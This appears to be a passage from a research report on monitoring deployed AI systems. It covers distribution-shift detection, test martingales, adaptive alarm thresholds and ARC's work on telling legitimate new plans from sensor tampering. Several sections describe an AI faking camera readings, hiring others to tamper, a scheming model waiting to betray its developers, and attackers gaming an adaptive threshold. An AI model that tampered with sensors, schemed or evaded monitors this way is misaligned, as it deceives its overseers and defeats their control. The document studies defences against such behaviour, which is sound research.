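Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, first trains an ordinary classifier, then searches for another that agrees with it on the training examples but disagrees with it on many of the new inputs. The training data can't determine which of the two is right, so Rejectron rejects the inputs on which they disagree. It repeats the search until no remaining candidate disagrees with the original classifier on more than a share ε of the new inputs.

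This limits errors because the correct classifier is one of the candidates. If the original classifier were still wrong on more than a share ε of the new inputs, the correct classifier would disagree with it on those inputs, and the search would continue. The algorithm also never rejects a training example, so it should seldom reject other inputs from P.

The guarantee requires a lot of data. For linear classifiers that use nine features, with a million examples each from P and Q and 95% confidence, Goldwasser and colleagues' formula limits rejections on P to about 3.4% and errors on Q to about 6.8%. The conformal bound on false alarms is much lower for the same amount of data, but it does not limit errors. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes of classifier, no other method can do much better than theirs.

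Rejectron can also reject inputs that come from a popular new feature. In one of the researchers' examples, the training data contain no positive cases, as when a developer has no examples of the harm to detect. The classifier then rejects any region with many new inputs and no training examples. That may be sensible when many lung scans show a new disease, but thousands of customers trying the same new tool can produce the same pattern. In another example, the researchers trained on handwritten lower-case letters and tested on a mixture of lower and upper case. A variant of the algorithm was highly accurate on the letters it accepted, and most of those it rejected were capitals, which for a monitor would be new but harmless inputs.

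Goldwasser and colleagues also warn that rejections may affect some groups more than others. Commercial systems that guessed a person's gender from a photograph were very inaccurate for people with dark skin, probably because most of the training photographs showed people with light skin. A classifier that rejected unfamiliar faces would make fewer errors but would not serve many of these people. They recommend collecting more diverse data in such cases, or not using machine learning at all.

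#### Newer results

Later work has mostly made these methods faster or extended them to new settings. Rejectron must repeatedly find the best classifier for a set of examples, which can take an impractical amount of computation even for simple kinds of classifier. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, replaced this step with an easier problem, called reliable learning, and proved that PQ learning is equivalent to it. However, researchers believe that even reliable learning takes too long for some basic kinds of classifier.

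Other researchers let the learner reject the whole set of new inputs if it detects a change in distribution. For a developer, this would mean pausing deployment instead of flagging individual requests. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) gives an efficient method of this kind for networks with one hidden layer, which are far simpler than a language model. Goel, Shetty and Vasilyan point out that earlier methods could reject everything after a tiny change. Their tolerant method accepts the new inputs if the total variation distance is at most roughly the allowed error rate. They also give faster algorithms for PQ learning when the training data follow a simple distribution, such as a Gaussian.

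Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*, made PQ learning faster for several more kinds of classifier, but their guarantee still limits rejections only on the training distribution. In one of their examples, training inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and new inputs between 0 and 1. The density ratio is at most 2, so a rule that rejects 1% of the training inputs can reject at most 2% of the new ones. If the new inputs lay between 2 and 3 instead, the same rule could reject all of them.

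Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) prove in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that, if nothing is known about the training distribution, an efficient method for deciding whether a whole set of inputs has changed can be turned into an efficient method for deciding which inputs to reject. The first task is therefore no easier than the second, and both are hard for some simple classifiers. For linear classifiers, they avoid this difficulty by letting the learner request the correct labels of inputs it chooses before it sees the new data. The closest equivalent for a monitor would be to have people judge the model's behaviour on artificial test cases.

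An AI agent's mistake at one step can affect later steps. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends PQ learning to systems that imitate an expert and can stop partway through a task. At each step, the method compares the system's chosen action with those of a few other policies that also fit the training data, and stops the system at the first disagreement. The system rarely stops in the training environment, and in a new environment it performs nearly as well as the expert until it stops.

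Goel, Pei and Wang give the example of a self-driving car trained only on dry, sunny roads. In a blizzard, it should detect that its training no longer applies and pull over. The guarantee doesn't limit how often this happens, so in a town where it snows all winter, the car could pull over on every trip, even those it could have completed safely.

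## False alarms over time, and monitors that learn from review

A developer who can't predict how deployment will differ from testing can look for changes as they happen, for example by testing every day whether the latest anomaly scores still resemble the calibration scores. An alarm from such a test concerns the whole stream of inputs instead of a single one. If each test has a 1% chance of a false alarm and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 26% after 30 days and 97% after a year.

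The developer could divide the 1% among a fixed number of planned tests, but this requires knowing when monitoring will end. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, add that this correction is too conservative because it ignores the dependence between the tests. A better method accumulates evidence and stays valid however often the developer checks the results.

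### Betting that something has changed

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) explains the method as a series of bets. A gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets that the inputs have changed. Each bet is on the next input's conformal p-value, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 if nothing has changed. A gambler who expects low p-values can take a bet that multiplies the money by 1.5 − p after each input. A p-value of 0.05 multiplies it by 1.45, and a p-value of 0.95 multiplies it by 0.55. If nothing has changed, the average multiplier is 1, so the gambler can't expect to gain unless low p-values have become more common.

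A sequence whose expected next value always equals its current value is a martingale. The gambler's money is a test martingale: it starts at 1, never becomes negative, and is a martingale as long as nothing has changed. Ville's inequality limits how often it grows large:

P(the money ever reaches C) ≤ 1/C

To see why, suppose the gambler stops betting as soon as the money reaches C. All the bets are fair, so the average amount after any number of bets is still 1. If a share x of gamblers have reached C by then, the average is at least x·C, because no gambler's money can go below zero. So x is at most 1/C. This limit holds for any number of bets, and therefore however long the monitor runs. If the monitor raises an alarm when the money reaches 100, the chance that it ever raises a false alarm is at most 1%.

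**Example – Thirteen unusual inputs**

If 13 inputs in a row each have a p-value of 0.05, the money grows from 1 to 1.45¹³ ≈ 125. A monitor with a threshold of 100 raises an alarm at the thirteenth input, although none of the 13 would be remarkable alone.

The bets are fair only if earlier p-values don't help predict the next one, but p-values from one fixed calibration set do. The developer can avoid this by ranking each new score among all earlier ones, including those from deployment, and breaking ties at random.

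A gambler who always bets on low p-values will lose nearly everything during a long uneventful period and then need many unusual inputs to recover. Prinster and colleagues limit this loss by dividing the money among bets on low p-values, bets on high p-values and no bet. They also describe a version that detects real changes sooner but guarantees only that the average wait for the first false alarm is at least C inputs.

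### A test with a simulated aircraft

*Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* (Luo, Sinha and colleagues, 2022) tested a guarantee of this kind in a flight simulator. An autonomous aircraft used a camera to taxi along a runway. The monitor paired one image from each trip with an earlier image, and a small neural network guessed which was more recent. If nothing has changed, the network can only be right half the time. Each correct guess multiplied the money by about 1.46, and each wrong guess by about 0.54.

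The monitor used a threshold of 100, which should guarantee a false alarm rate of at most 1%. In 300 trials without a change, it raised two false alarms, a rate of 0.67%. This is consistent with the guarantee but doesn't confirm it, because with so few false alarms the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1% to 2.4%.

The monitor also detected changes quickly. In 100 trials in which daylight gradually changed to night, it raised an alarm after about 14 trips on average and never missed the change. A martingale that used the distance between images took about 161 trips and missed the change 34 times. In another test, a physical robot repeatedly approached a docking target while the researchers covered more and more of the target with white strips. The monitor raised an alarm on the 21st attempt, and the robot first failed on the 30th.

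The promised 1% applies only when nothing has changed. Darkness caused the simulated aircraft to run off the runway, but the monitor would have detected nightfall just as quickly if the aircraft had been able to steer in the dark. Likewise, if a shop gives its AI assistant access to a calendar and the anomaly scores change as a result, an alarm is correct even if the assistant handles every calendar request properly.

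Luo and colleagues also point out that a single unusual sample isn't enough to tell whether the distribution has changed or a rare event has occurred. They intended their monitor to inform decisions between trips, not to stop an aircraft during one.

### Monitors that ignore harmless change

To ignore harmless changes, a monitor needs evidence about whether the model is making more errors. Researchers have developed several ways to get it, mostly for classifiers and other predictive models. These methods detect changes across many inputs, so they wouldn't catch one act of sabotage among a million normal actions. But a developer could use them to learn when an internal monitor needs recalibration.

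#### Checking the model's answers

Podkopaev and Ramdas track the model's error rate directly. Before deployment, the developer measures errors on labelled test inputs and computes U, an upper bound on the true average error. During deployment, people supply the correct answers for at least some inputs, either immediately or after a delay. The monitor uses these answers to compute Lₜ, a lower bound on the average error since deployment began, and raises an alarm when

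Lₜ > U + tolerance

where the tolerance is the increase in errors that the developer is willing to accept. Lₜ is valid at all times simultaneously, so the developer can check it after every input. Suppose U is too low with probability at most δ₁, and Lₜ is ever too high with probability at most δ₂. If the average error stays within the tolerance, the chance that the monitor ever raises an alarm is at most δ₁ + δ₂.

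The guarantee assumes that inputs are independent and that no single error can count for more than a fixed maximum. It allows the distribution to change in any way. For example, users can adopt a new tool or switch languages without causing a false alarm, as long as the model still performs well.

**Example – A slow alarm**

A developer checks 10,000 test answers and finds that 3% are wrong. With a standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality) and δ₁ = 0.5%, U is about 4.6%. If the tolerance is two percentage points, Lₜ must exceed 6.6% to cause an alarm.

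Now suppose the error rate stays at 3% for 100,000 inputs and then jumps to 20%. The average since deployment began doesn't reach 6.6% until about 27,000 inputs later.

Podkopaev and Ramdas also describe a version that starts a new test at every input and raises an alarm when any test does. Recent errors don't have to outweigh a long good period before it raises an alarm, but its guarantee concerns the average time to a false alarm, and it requires much more computation.

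A developer could apply the same test to an internal monitor by counting each false alarm as an error. People would only have to check the inputs the monitor flagged, since only those can be false alarms. The test would show when false alarms had become more common than in testing.

#### Estimating errors without answers

People often can't check a model's answers in time, for example when it predicts whether a borrower will repay a loan. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) train a second model to estimate the first model's error on each input. The estimates don't have to be accurate, as long as inputs with large errors usually get higher estimates than the rest. The developer uses labelled test data to choose a cutoff, and the monitor counts how many inputs in deployment have estimates above it.

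**Example – Subtracting the mistakes**

In testing, 10% of inputs have large errors. The error estimator selects 8% of inputs, 6.5 percentage points correctly and 1.5 by mistake. In deployment it selects 14%. If it still selects at most 1.5% of inputs by mistake, at least 12.5% of inputs have large errors. The monitor raises an alarm if this 2.5-point increase from 10% is larger than the tolerance and the margins for sampling error.

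The developer sets an upper limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm again. But this guarantee assumes that the inputs the estimator selects by mistake don't become more common in deployment. In the paper's experiments, this assumption held only about half the time, although most violations were small, often less than one percentage point.

They argue that a large violation would require a change that specifically affects inputs with low errors but high estimates. Legitimate novelty could be such a change. If calendar requests make up 1% of traffic, and the estimator selects all of them even though the model handles them properly, the share of traffic selected by mistake rises by one percentage point.

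In tests on four datasets with artificial changes, a more sensitive version of the monitor detected 83% of harmful changes, and 11% of its alarms were false. Simply averaging the estimated errors detected 67%, and 41% of the alarms were false. On more realistic data, taken from the US census in different states and years, the monitor detected 48% of harmful changes, and about 2% of its alarms were false.

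*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines automatic estimates of the error rate with a small number of answers checked by people. Suppose an automatic judge finds errors in 2% of a large set of unchecked answers. On a smaller set, people find errors in 5% of answers and the judge finds them in 3%. The judge underestimates the error rate on the smaller set by two percentage points, so the corrected estimate for the large set is 2% + (5% − 3%) = 4%.

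This correction works on average even if the judge is inaccurate, so the guarantee on false alarms doesn't depend on the judge's accuracy. An inaccurate judge only makes the monitor slower to detect harm. But the checked answers must come from the same distribution as the unchecked ones, so people can't check only the answers to inputs that an internal monitor has flagged.

#### Measuring disagreement

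*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes D3M, a monitor that looks for disagreement between models, as Rejectron does. During deployment, it needs only unlabelled inputs. D3M trains the last layer of a classifier to represent many plausible versions of that layer. For many batches of trusted inputs, it samples some of these versions and records the highest rate at which any of them disagrees with the classifier's usual answers. It raises an alarm if the highest rate on a new batch is in the top fraction α of the recorded rates.

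Nguyen and colleagues prove that an idealised version of D3M has a false alarm rate of at most about α after a harmless change. The proof covers classifiers with two possible answers and assumes that the correct answer to a given input never changes. The limit applies to each batch separately, so a developer who tests a batch every week with α = 10% should allow for about five false alarms a year.

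Under the proof's narrow definition, a change is harmless only if no classifier that performs well in training disagrees with the model more often on the new inputs than on the old ones. If the training data don't determine how to handle calendar requests, a change that brings many of them can count as harmful, even if the model handles each one correctly.

The researchers tested D3M on hospital records with a model that predicts whether a patient will die within 14 days. They trained the model on records from before 2018. Its performance hardly changed on later records, and D3M rarely raised an alarm on them. Another version, trained only on patients aged 18 to 52, performed much worse on other age groups, and D3M detected the decline. Results on small batches varied more. With 50 inputs, D3M detected 99% of harmful changes in tissue images but only 69% in heart disease data, with large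 differences between runs.

#### Adapting the bets

WATCH, the monitor that Prinster and colleagues developed, tries to adapt to a change before raising an alarm. It scores each input by how far the model's prediction is from the correct answer, so it needs the correct answers during deployment. A test martingale computed only from the inputs detects when their distribution has changed. WATCH then estimates the density ratios and uses them to reweight the calibration set. It computes a separate martingale from the reweighted p-values and raises an alarm when this martingale reaches C.

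The chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1/C if the relation between inputs and answers stays the same and the density ratios are correct. The guarantee also requires that each new case doesn't depend on the order of earlier cases, though it can depend on which cases they were. Prinster and colleagues added this condition in a later version of their paper, after constructing a counterexample with three observations.

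One test of WATCH used a survey of medical spending in which the mix of people changed after the 500th of 3,000 cases. The change was harmless, because the prediction ranges still contained the true value at least 90% of the time. An ordinary martingale raised an alarm, but WATCH adapted to the change and raised none. In a test on photographs, WATCH raised no alarm when fewer than half the images were slightly brightened, but it did when about 70% were strongly brightened.

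WATCH also detected harmful changes faster than the monitor by Podkopaev and Ramdas. When the relation between inputs and answers changed, WATCH raised an alarm after an average of 116 to 190 inputs, depending on the dataset, while the other monitor took 537 to 803. Both had a 1% limit on false alarms.

However, WATCH is less selective about what it detects. Because it bets on both low and high p-values, it can raise an alarm when errors become unusually small. It may also raise one when the inputs have changed too much for it to adapt, even though the model may not have failed.

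### A threshold that responds to review

After an alarm about the whole stream, the developer still has to decide how to change the monitor. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) proposed a rule that adjusts automatically after each result. For an internal monitor, the rule raises the threshold after each false alarm that reviewers identify and lowers it slightly after each input that causes no alarm.

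Suppose anomaly scores lie between 0 and 1. A developer can ensure this by using 1 minus the conformal p-value as the score. Let τₜ be the threshold for the t-th legitimate input, and let eₜ be 1 if this input causes a false alarm and 0 otherwise. With a target false alarm rate α and a step size γ, the rule is

τₜ₊₁ = τₜ + γ(eₜ − α)

With α = 1% and γ = 0.01, a false alarm raises the threshold by 0.0099, and each unflagged legitimate input lowers it by 0.0001. One false alarm therefore offsets 99 unflagged legitimate inputs. If reviewers confirm that a flagged input was harmful, the threshold stays the same.

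Adding up the changes over T legitimate inputs gives the long-run false alarm rate:

average of eₜ = α + (τ_T₊₁ − τ₁)/(γT)

The threshold can't move far outside the range from 0 to 1. Above 1, no input can cause an alarm, so the threshold falls. Below 0, every input causes one, so the threshold rises. If the threshold starts in this range, the total change is less than 1 + γ, and therefore

average of eₜ ≤ α + (1 + γ)/(γT)

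| Step size γ | Rise after a false alarm, α = 1% | Maximum excess over the target after 1,000 inputs | After 100,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.00099 | 100 percentage points | 1.0 point |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 10.1 points | 0.10 points |
| 0.1 | 0.099 | 1.1 points | 0.011 points |

The proof doesn't use probability, so the bound holds for any sequence of inputs, even one that an attacker chooses. Such a bound requires an adjustable threshold, which moves above the scores of legitimate inputs once the false alarms begin.

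#### What the long-run bound leaves out

The bound limits the average false alarm rate over a long period, but false alarms can still come in bursts. With γ = 0.01 and a target of 1%, a run of 10,000 very ordinary inputs can lower the threshold from 1 to 0. If the next inputs are legitimate but all score 0.99, they cause about 100 false alarms in a row, even though the average over the whole period is still about 1%. If reviewers need a day to review an alarm, the threshold can't rise until the next day, and the burst may be much longer.

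The rule also depends on correct reviews. If reviewers mistake half of the false alarms for real harm, the rule keeps the recognised false alarms at 1%, so the true rate is about 2%. If they mistake harm for a false alarm, the threshold rises and the monitor may miss similar harm later. Nobody reviews inputs that cause no alarm, so the rule treats a missed detection like a legitimate input and lowers the threshold by the same amount.

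Even with perfect reviews, the monitor may miss more harm as the threshold rises.

**Example – A popular new tool**

With a target of 1% and γ = 0.01, the threshold starts at about 0.99. Calendar requests then grow to 20% of legitimate traffic, and each one scores 0.999. Whenever the threshold drops below 0.999, a calendar request soon causes a false alarm, which raises the threshold to about 1.008.

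The monitor now raises one false alarm per 100 legitimate inputs, as intended. But for about 85 of every 100 inputs, the threshold is above 1, so the monitor can't flag anything. A harmful input with a score of 0.998, which the original threshold would have caught, almost always gets through.

A smaller step size would keep the threshold from rising so far above 1, but the monitor would still miss most harmful inputs that score below the calendar requests. An attacker could also exploit the rule by sending strange but harmless requests just before a harmful one.

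### Updating what counts as normal

Instead of raising the threshold, a developer can add reviewed examples of the new activity to the trusted set and refit the monitor, so that calendar requests get lower scores.

Computer security offers a precedent. *Anomaly Detection in the Open World* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2023) studied detectors that learn only from normal network traffic, system logs and logins. Software patches, new devices and new protocols can change what is normal, and the detectors then raise many false alarms and can also miss attacks.

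A system called OWAD compares the distributions of a detector's outputs on old and new data. If they differ, OWAD tries to reproduce the new distribution by combining many old samples with as few new ones as possible. People label only the selected new samples and remove any attacks. OWAD then updates the detector with the remaining samples. It limits how much it changes the parameters that matter most for activity that is still normal, because otherwise the detector could forget that activity while learning the new.

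Han and colleagues report that OWAD adapted better than earlier methods and needed far fewer labels. They also tested it in an initial deployment on logs from a system that controls electricity supply. As with an adjustable threshold, the result depends on the people who label the samples. If they label an attack as normal, the detector learns to ignore similar attacks.

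## Separating a new way of doing the right thing from a false appearance of it

Refitting a monitor on reviewed examples helps only if reviewers can tell good behaviour from bad. In the vault example, they may not be able to, because a fake diamond or a hacked camera can produce the same picture as the real diamond. The monitor itself would then have to distinguish a legitimate new plan from tampering. ARC has looked for ways to do this since 2022, but none has become a working method.

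### Three ways for the diamond to appear safe

In the appendix to ARC's original proposal, Christiano describes a kind of false alarm that he considers much more severe than those his ε rule produces on familiar inputs. He supposes that the diamond can appear safe for three reasons:

- nobody tries to steal it
- someone tries, but a clever defence stops them
- someone steals it and tampers with the sensors.

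Suppose the trusted set contains no attempted robberies. Christiano thought that a detector of new reasons could probably distinguish tampering from a clever defence, which is what developers want. But it may also distinguish a clever defence from a night without robbers, and it would then flag the defence and the tampering as equally suspicious, even if the AI understood all along how to stop a robber.

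Moving the threshold may not help, because a legitimate defence can be more unusual than tampering. For example, beating the devil at chess probably takes more unfamiliar computation than replaying an old recording. Existing monitors also respond to harmless novelty. Keenan and colleagues tested their monitor mainly on backdoors, but they report preliminary evidence that it also detects out-of-distribution images.

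Christiano argued that a monitor with this flaw would still be useful. An AI that can't use new mechanisms to protect the diamond might still find plans that no human could understand, as long as the diamond appears on camera in the usual way. But he hoped to remove the flaw by changing what the monitor compares with the trusted set.

### Monitoring only part of the process

In his interview with Filan, Xu summarized the proposed solution as "for the normal reason, for any reason". The AI may keep the diamond safe for any reason, including one that never occurred in testing, but the diamond must appear on camera for the normal reason, which is that it is there.

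Xu imagined an AI with three parts. A policy proposes an action, a predictor works out what the cameras will show, and a checker looks for a diamond in the predicted picture. If the monitor covers all three parts, it may flag the chess game because the policy has never reasoned about chess. Xu therefore suggested monitoring only the predictor and the checker. The monitor then ignores how the AI came up with the action and examines only how the action leads to a picture of a diamond.

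Filan objected that a neural network isn't neatly divided into these parts. Developers would have to find them inside a trained network, which may be as hard as finding its mechanisms, or build the network in separate parts from the start. Xu instead suggested using a separate predictor as good as the one the AI uses to choose its actions, but he couldn't say how developers would check that it was as good, and he didn't consider the idea particularly plausible.

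Even a perfect division would not be enough. To predict the picture, the predictor must infer that the AI wins the game and that the devil then spares the diamond, and this chain of events is also new. The monitor should ignore everything that leads up to the diamond being safe and examine only what happens between the diamond and the picture. This requires locating the diamond in the predictor's computation, where nobody can label it.

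### Locating the diamond with two sensors

A single sensor can't distinguish a new way of doing the right thing from a false appearance of it. The AI wins the game, the devil leaves, the diamond stays, light reaches the camera, and the camera records a picture. The picture alone gives no way to single out "the diamond stays" from the other links in this causal chain.

Christiano therefore adds a pressure plate under the diamond. A normal picture and a normal plate reading share the same causes up to the point where the diamond stays in place. After that, the diamond affects the picture through light and the reading through weight.

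Statisticians face a similar problem when they need to tell a broken gauge from a real change in pressure. Suhr, Kaltenpoth and Vreeken (2026), in *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies*, show that under their assumptions, the data can reveal how often each occurs only if the pressure affects another measurement, because a real change then alters that measurement and a broken gauge doesn't. They call the real change a "mechanistic anomaly", a term that here has nothing to do with the inside of an AI. Their method also prefers explanations with few separate faults. This suits accidents, but someone who deliberately alters every gauge to match could mislead it.

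#### Why the sensors agree

Xu illustrated the two-sensor idea with simple numbers. Suppose that the vault contains a diamond on half of the nights in the trusted set, so each sensor indicates a diamond half the time. If the sensors were independent, both would indicate a diamond on 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of nights. In fact both do so on 50% of nights, because the same diamond causes both readings. The difference is the covariance of the two sensors:

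P(both) − P(camera) × P(plate) = 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25

An explanation of the model's predictions has to account for this difference, so it must include the diamond as a common cause, though it can omit some rare coincidences.

**Example – Two errors at once**

On nights without a diamond, each sensor independently has a one in 1,000 chance of wrongly indicating one. Both are wrong on about one such night in a million. An explanation that ignores simultaneous errors still accounts for well over 99.9% of the cases in which both sensors indicate a diamond.

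Now suppose the AI deliberately causes both errors on the same night. For that night, the explanation that ignores simultaneous errors fails completely.

Xu proposed treating a mechanism as suspicious if we can explain training almost as well without it but need it to explain the new case.

#### The test for a new plan

To test a plan, the developer considers every set of mechanisms that meets three conditions:

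- it explains at least 99.9% of the variation in the model's behaviour on the trusted set, including the agreement between the sensors
- it explains why the camera will indicate a diamond under the new plan
- it explains why the plate will indicate a diamond under the new plan.

The monitor raises an alarm if at least one of these sets fails to explain why *both* sensors will indicate a diamond.

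Xu acknowledged that this sounds absurd, since if each sensor indicates a diamond, then both do. But a set of mechanisms in this sense is not a complete logical argument, so it can include an error in the camera and an error in the plate while leaving out the effect of the two errors together.

Suppose the AI builds its first wall and stops a robber. To explain either the camera's or the plate's reading, a set of mechanisms must include the fact that the wall kept the diamond in place. The set must also include the link from a safe diamond to the sensors' agreement, because this link explains nearly all of the agreement in training. Every permitted set therefore explains why both sensors indicate a diamond, so the monitor raises no alarm.

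If the AI tampers with both sensors instead, a permitted set of mechanisms must include tampering with each sensor. But joint tampering contributed almost nothing to the sensors' agreement in training, so the developer can leave out its effect on the two together. The remaining mechanisms don't explain why both sensors indicate a diamond, so the monitor raises an alarm.

| Why the diamond appears safe | Monitor that flags every new reason | Two-sensor test, if it works as intended |
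|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | No alarm | No alarm |
| A new wall stops the robber | False alarm | No alarm |
| Someone tampers with both sensors | Correct alarm | Correct alarm |

**Example – Five levers**

In another example from Xu, a robber is on the way, and a plan consists of pulling some of five levers. Each pull costs $1. Pulling the first three levers builds a wall. The fourth switches on one sensor, and the fifth switches on the other.

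A search for the cheapest plan that makes both sensors indicate a diamond will choose levers four and five, which cost $2. The two-sensor test should reject that plan, so the search has to choose the wall, which costs $3.

ARC also suggested a small experiment in which researchers would know the right answer. In the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch between live and dead according to fixed rules, a pattern called a glider moves diagonally. Two sensors are 50 rows and 50 columns apart. In training, whenever the far sensor detects a live cell 200 steps after the near one, a single glider has passed over both. A successful method would flag cases where two separate gliders produce the same readings by coincidence.

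### Chess, a meteor and a sixth camera

The two-sensor test should distinguish the two outcomes of Filan's chess game. If the AI beats the devil, the diamond stays in place and causes both readings, however strange the game was. If the AI loses and falsifies the readings, the diamond is no longer their common cause.

In the meteor example, the AI must protect living people instead of a diamond. If it builds an unprecedented shield, the people survive and appear on camera because they are alive. If it uses the distraction to kill them and fakes the pictures, the test should raise an alarm. If it kills them without faking the pictures, the predicted pictures will show the deaths, and people can reject the plan without a special monitor.

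This reasoning assumes that the predictor honestly reports what the sensors will show. Xu made this assumption for simplicity and said it would often be unrealistic. The test also covers only what the sensors measure. An AI that protects the diamond by injuring passers-by would pass, because the diamond really is safe.

Filan's harder objection was that if the AI is very capable, its wish to make the diamond appear safe could be the common cause of both readings. Xu replied that wanting something doesn't make it happen, so an explanation must also describe how the action changes the camera and how it changes the plate. He admitted that he found this part confusing.

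Christiano's version of the test allows for a robber who causes both false readings. The developer keeps the link from the robber to each sensor but drops the link from the robber to the sensors' agreement, because that link explained so little in training. Like Xu's list of known mechanisms, this works only if the trusted set is free of bad behaviour. To check that, Xu tentatively suggested starting from an untrained policy, whose random actions couldn't produce a successful hack, and testing whether diamonds appear for the same reasons under the trained policy.

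#### Improvements to the sensors

Legitimate changes to the sensors could also cause false alarms. Filan imagined two people who watch the camera feeds and report whether everyone is well. If the AI keeps the two observers from falling ill or helps them talk to each other, their reports become more accurate, but the correlation between the reports changes.

Xu first assumed that people would design and install all improvements themselves. If they add a sixth camera to a set of five, the monitor at first ignores it. The developer then collects a new trusted set, uses the original five cameras to confirm that people are well, and defines normal behaviour in terms of all six. The developer can repeat this process as long as some sensors stay unchanged at each step. If the developer replaces all the cameras at once, nobody can check the new ones against the old.

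### How strange a harmless event has to be

David Matolcsi, the former Alignment Research Center (ARC) researcher who expected false alarms over new drilling machines, doubts that any test based on normal reasons will correctly separate a new way of doing the right thing from a false appearance of it. On its blog, ARC recommended his posts as an examination of the obstacles it faces.

In one of his examples, a robber sends a swarm of nanobots to lift the diamond out of the vault. The AI shoots them down with a swarm of its own, and the diamond falls back into place. The trusted set contains no nanobots, and the battle may depend on new physics. Matolcsi finds it hard to believe that a monitor could count this as the usual reason for the diamond to be there and still count sensor tampering as unusual.

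His colleagues agreed that a monitor with only normal examples would probably flag the nanobots. The dispute over the drilling machine was about whether such a monitor would also flag much less unusual events. The answer determines whether a developer's monitor would fail only in rare emergencies or whenever a burglar uses new equipment.

### Looking for half-finished tampering

ARC aims for methods that work in the worst case, so it needed an answer even if such events are rare. One proposal relies on the contradictions that tampering tends to leave if someone does only half of it, a feature that doesn't depend on novelty.

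*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) describes how tampering can look different from honest failure, an idea it credits largely to ARC. If an AI tries to hack two cameras but succeeds with only one, the two pictures contradict each other. If it does honest work badly, people are more likely to see a consistently bad result.

A developer could apply the idea before the AI acts by deleting some actions from a plan and using the predictor to compute what the cameras would show.

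**Example – Deleting part of a plan**

In an honest plan, the AI locks the door and sounds a siren. Without the lock, the robber may escape with the diamond, but both cameras would still show the same thing, an empty vault.

In a dishonest plan, the AI lets the robber in and plays old footage on cameras A and B. If the developer deletes the action that affects camera B, camera A still shows a diamond but camera B shows an empty vault, so the developer rejects the plan.

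A new defence, however strange, should pass this test if no part of it creates a contradiction between the cameras. Matolcsi thought the idea was clever but saw several difficulties.

#### Too many parts to delete

A plan with 50 actions has about a quadrillion (2⁵⁰) subsets, so the developer can't test them all. Matolcsi wasn't very worried, because a more efficient search probably exists. In the example, a random half of the plan contains exactly one of the two false recordings half the time, so the chance that ten random subsets all miss the tampering is one in 1,024. If hacking each camera takes many steps, deleting one action at a time should work better. A plan with many steps and several backups would be harder to expose.

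It is less clear what the developer should delete, because an advanced AI may express its plans in an internal code that people can't read. Developers could still alter parts of the code at random, or add noise to the AI's activations, and look for contradictions. Matolcsi thought these experiments were promising but saw little connection to ARC's work on explanations.

#### Hired help

An AI could also pay someone to tamper with every camera, or build another AI to do it. If the developer deletes that single action, nobody tampers with the cameras, the robber takes the diamond, and both cameras show an empty vault, so the plan looks honest.

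ARC hoped to solve this by deleting parts of the explanation instead of parts of the plan. The explanation would include, as separate facts, that the hired people will tamper with camera A and that they will tamper with camera B. Leaving out one would produce a contradiction. But the explanation of an honest plan also contains facts, such as the constancy of gravity, and Matolcsi had no idea whether the predicted pictures would remain consistent without them.

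In the Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, Christiano suggests dealing separately with cases where the AI hires outside agents to do the tampering. People could supervise the AI's actions closely and look for signs that it is delegating the tampering. He thinks a method that works when no outside agents are involved may still be worth having, even if it needs this extra supervision.

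#### A robber who also tampers

The proposal works worst when the robber wants to hack the cameras. Suppose the AI protects the diamond and both cameras. If the developer deletes the defences of the diamond and camera A, the robber steals the diamond and makes camera A show a false picture, while camera B shows an empty vault. The cameras contradict each other, so the developer rejects an honest plan.

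Roger and colleagues make the same objection. Evidence of tampering can appear in the altered plan both when the AI has protected the sensors and when someone has hacked them. The test would therefore tend to reject honest defences just when the sensors need defending. According to Matolcsi, ARC acknowledged this weakness and had no solution.

### An AI that waits for its chance

The vault tests concern an AI whose plans produce false readings. A scheming model, by contrast, behaves well in testing because good behaviour helps it gain power later, and it acts against its developers when it can succeed.

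Christiano hoped that such a betrayal would involve a recognisably different mechanism. His example was a model that predicts videos but secretly wants to produce paperclips. In training, its answers vary because its beliefs about the videos vary, while its decision to answer honestly stays fixed. When it starts to give false answers to help a robot rebellion, the variation comes from its strategy, though the same parts of the model may be active in both cases.

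Matolcsi doubted that developers could rely on this distinction, for much the same reason as Filan in his example of learning chess. Defining the usual reason narrowly, such as honest prediction, may cause many false alarms, while a broad definition, such as whatever helps the model gain power in the long run, also covers the betrayal. Matolcsi added that even a narrow definition could include some bad behaviour, because the model might already have undermined its developers in small ways during training.

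He accepted that a suitable definition might exist, but didn't understand why ARC expected one.

#### A slow model that defines the right answer

ARC often studied an easier problem, called safe distillation, to avoid this dispute. Suppose developers have a trusted model that gives safe answers but reasons very slowly. They train a faster model to give the same answers, but worry that it may be scheming. If a question has a single correct answer, an anomaly occurs when the fast model's answer differs from the one the trusted model would give.

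With this definition, new reasoning isn't suspicious in itself. The fast model can solve an unfamiliar problem in an unfamiliar way, and an alarm is false if its answer would agree with the slow model's. The monitor has to work about as quickly as the fast model, so it can't run the slow one on every question. Running the slow model on a random sample would show how often the two disagree, but probably wouldn't stop a single rare betrayal.

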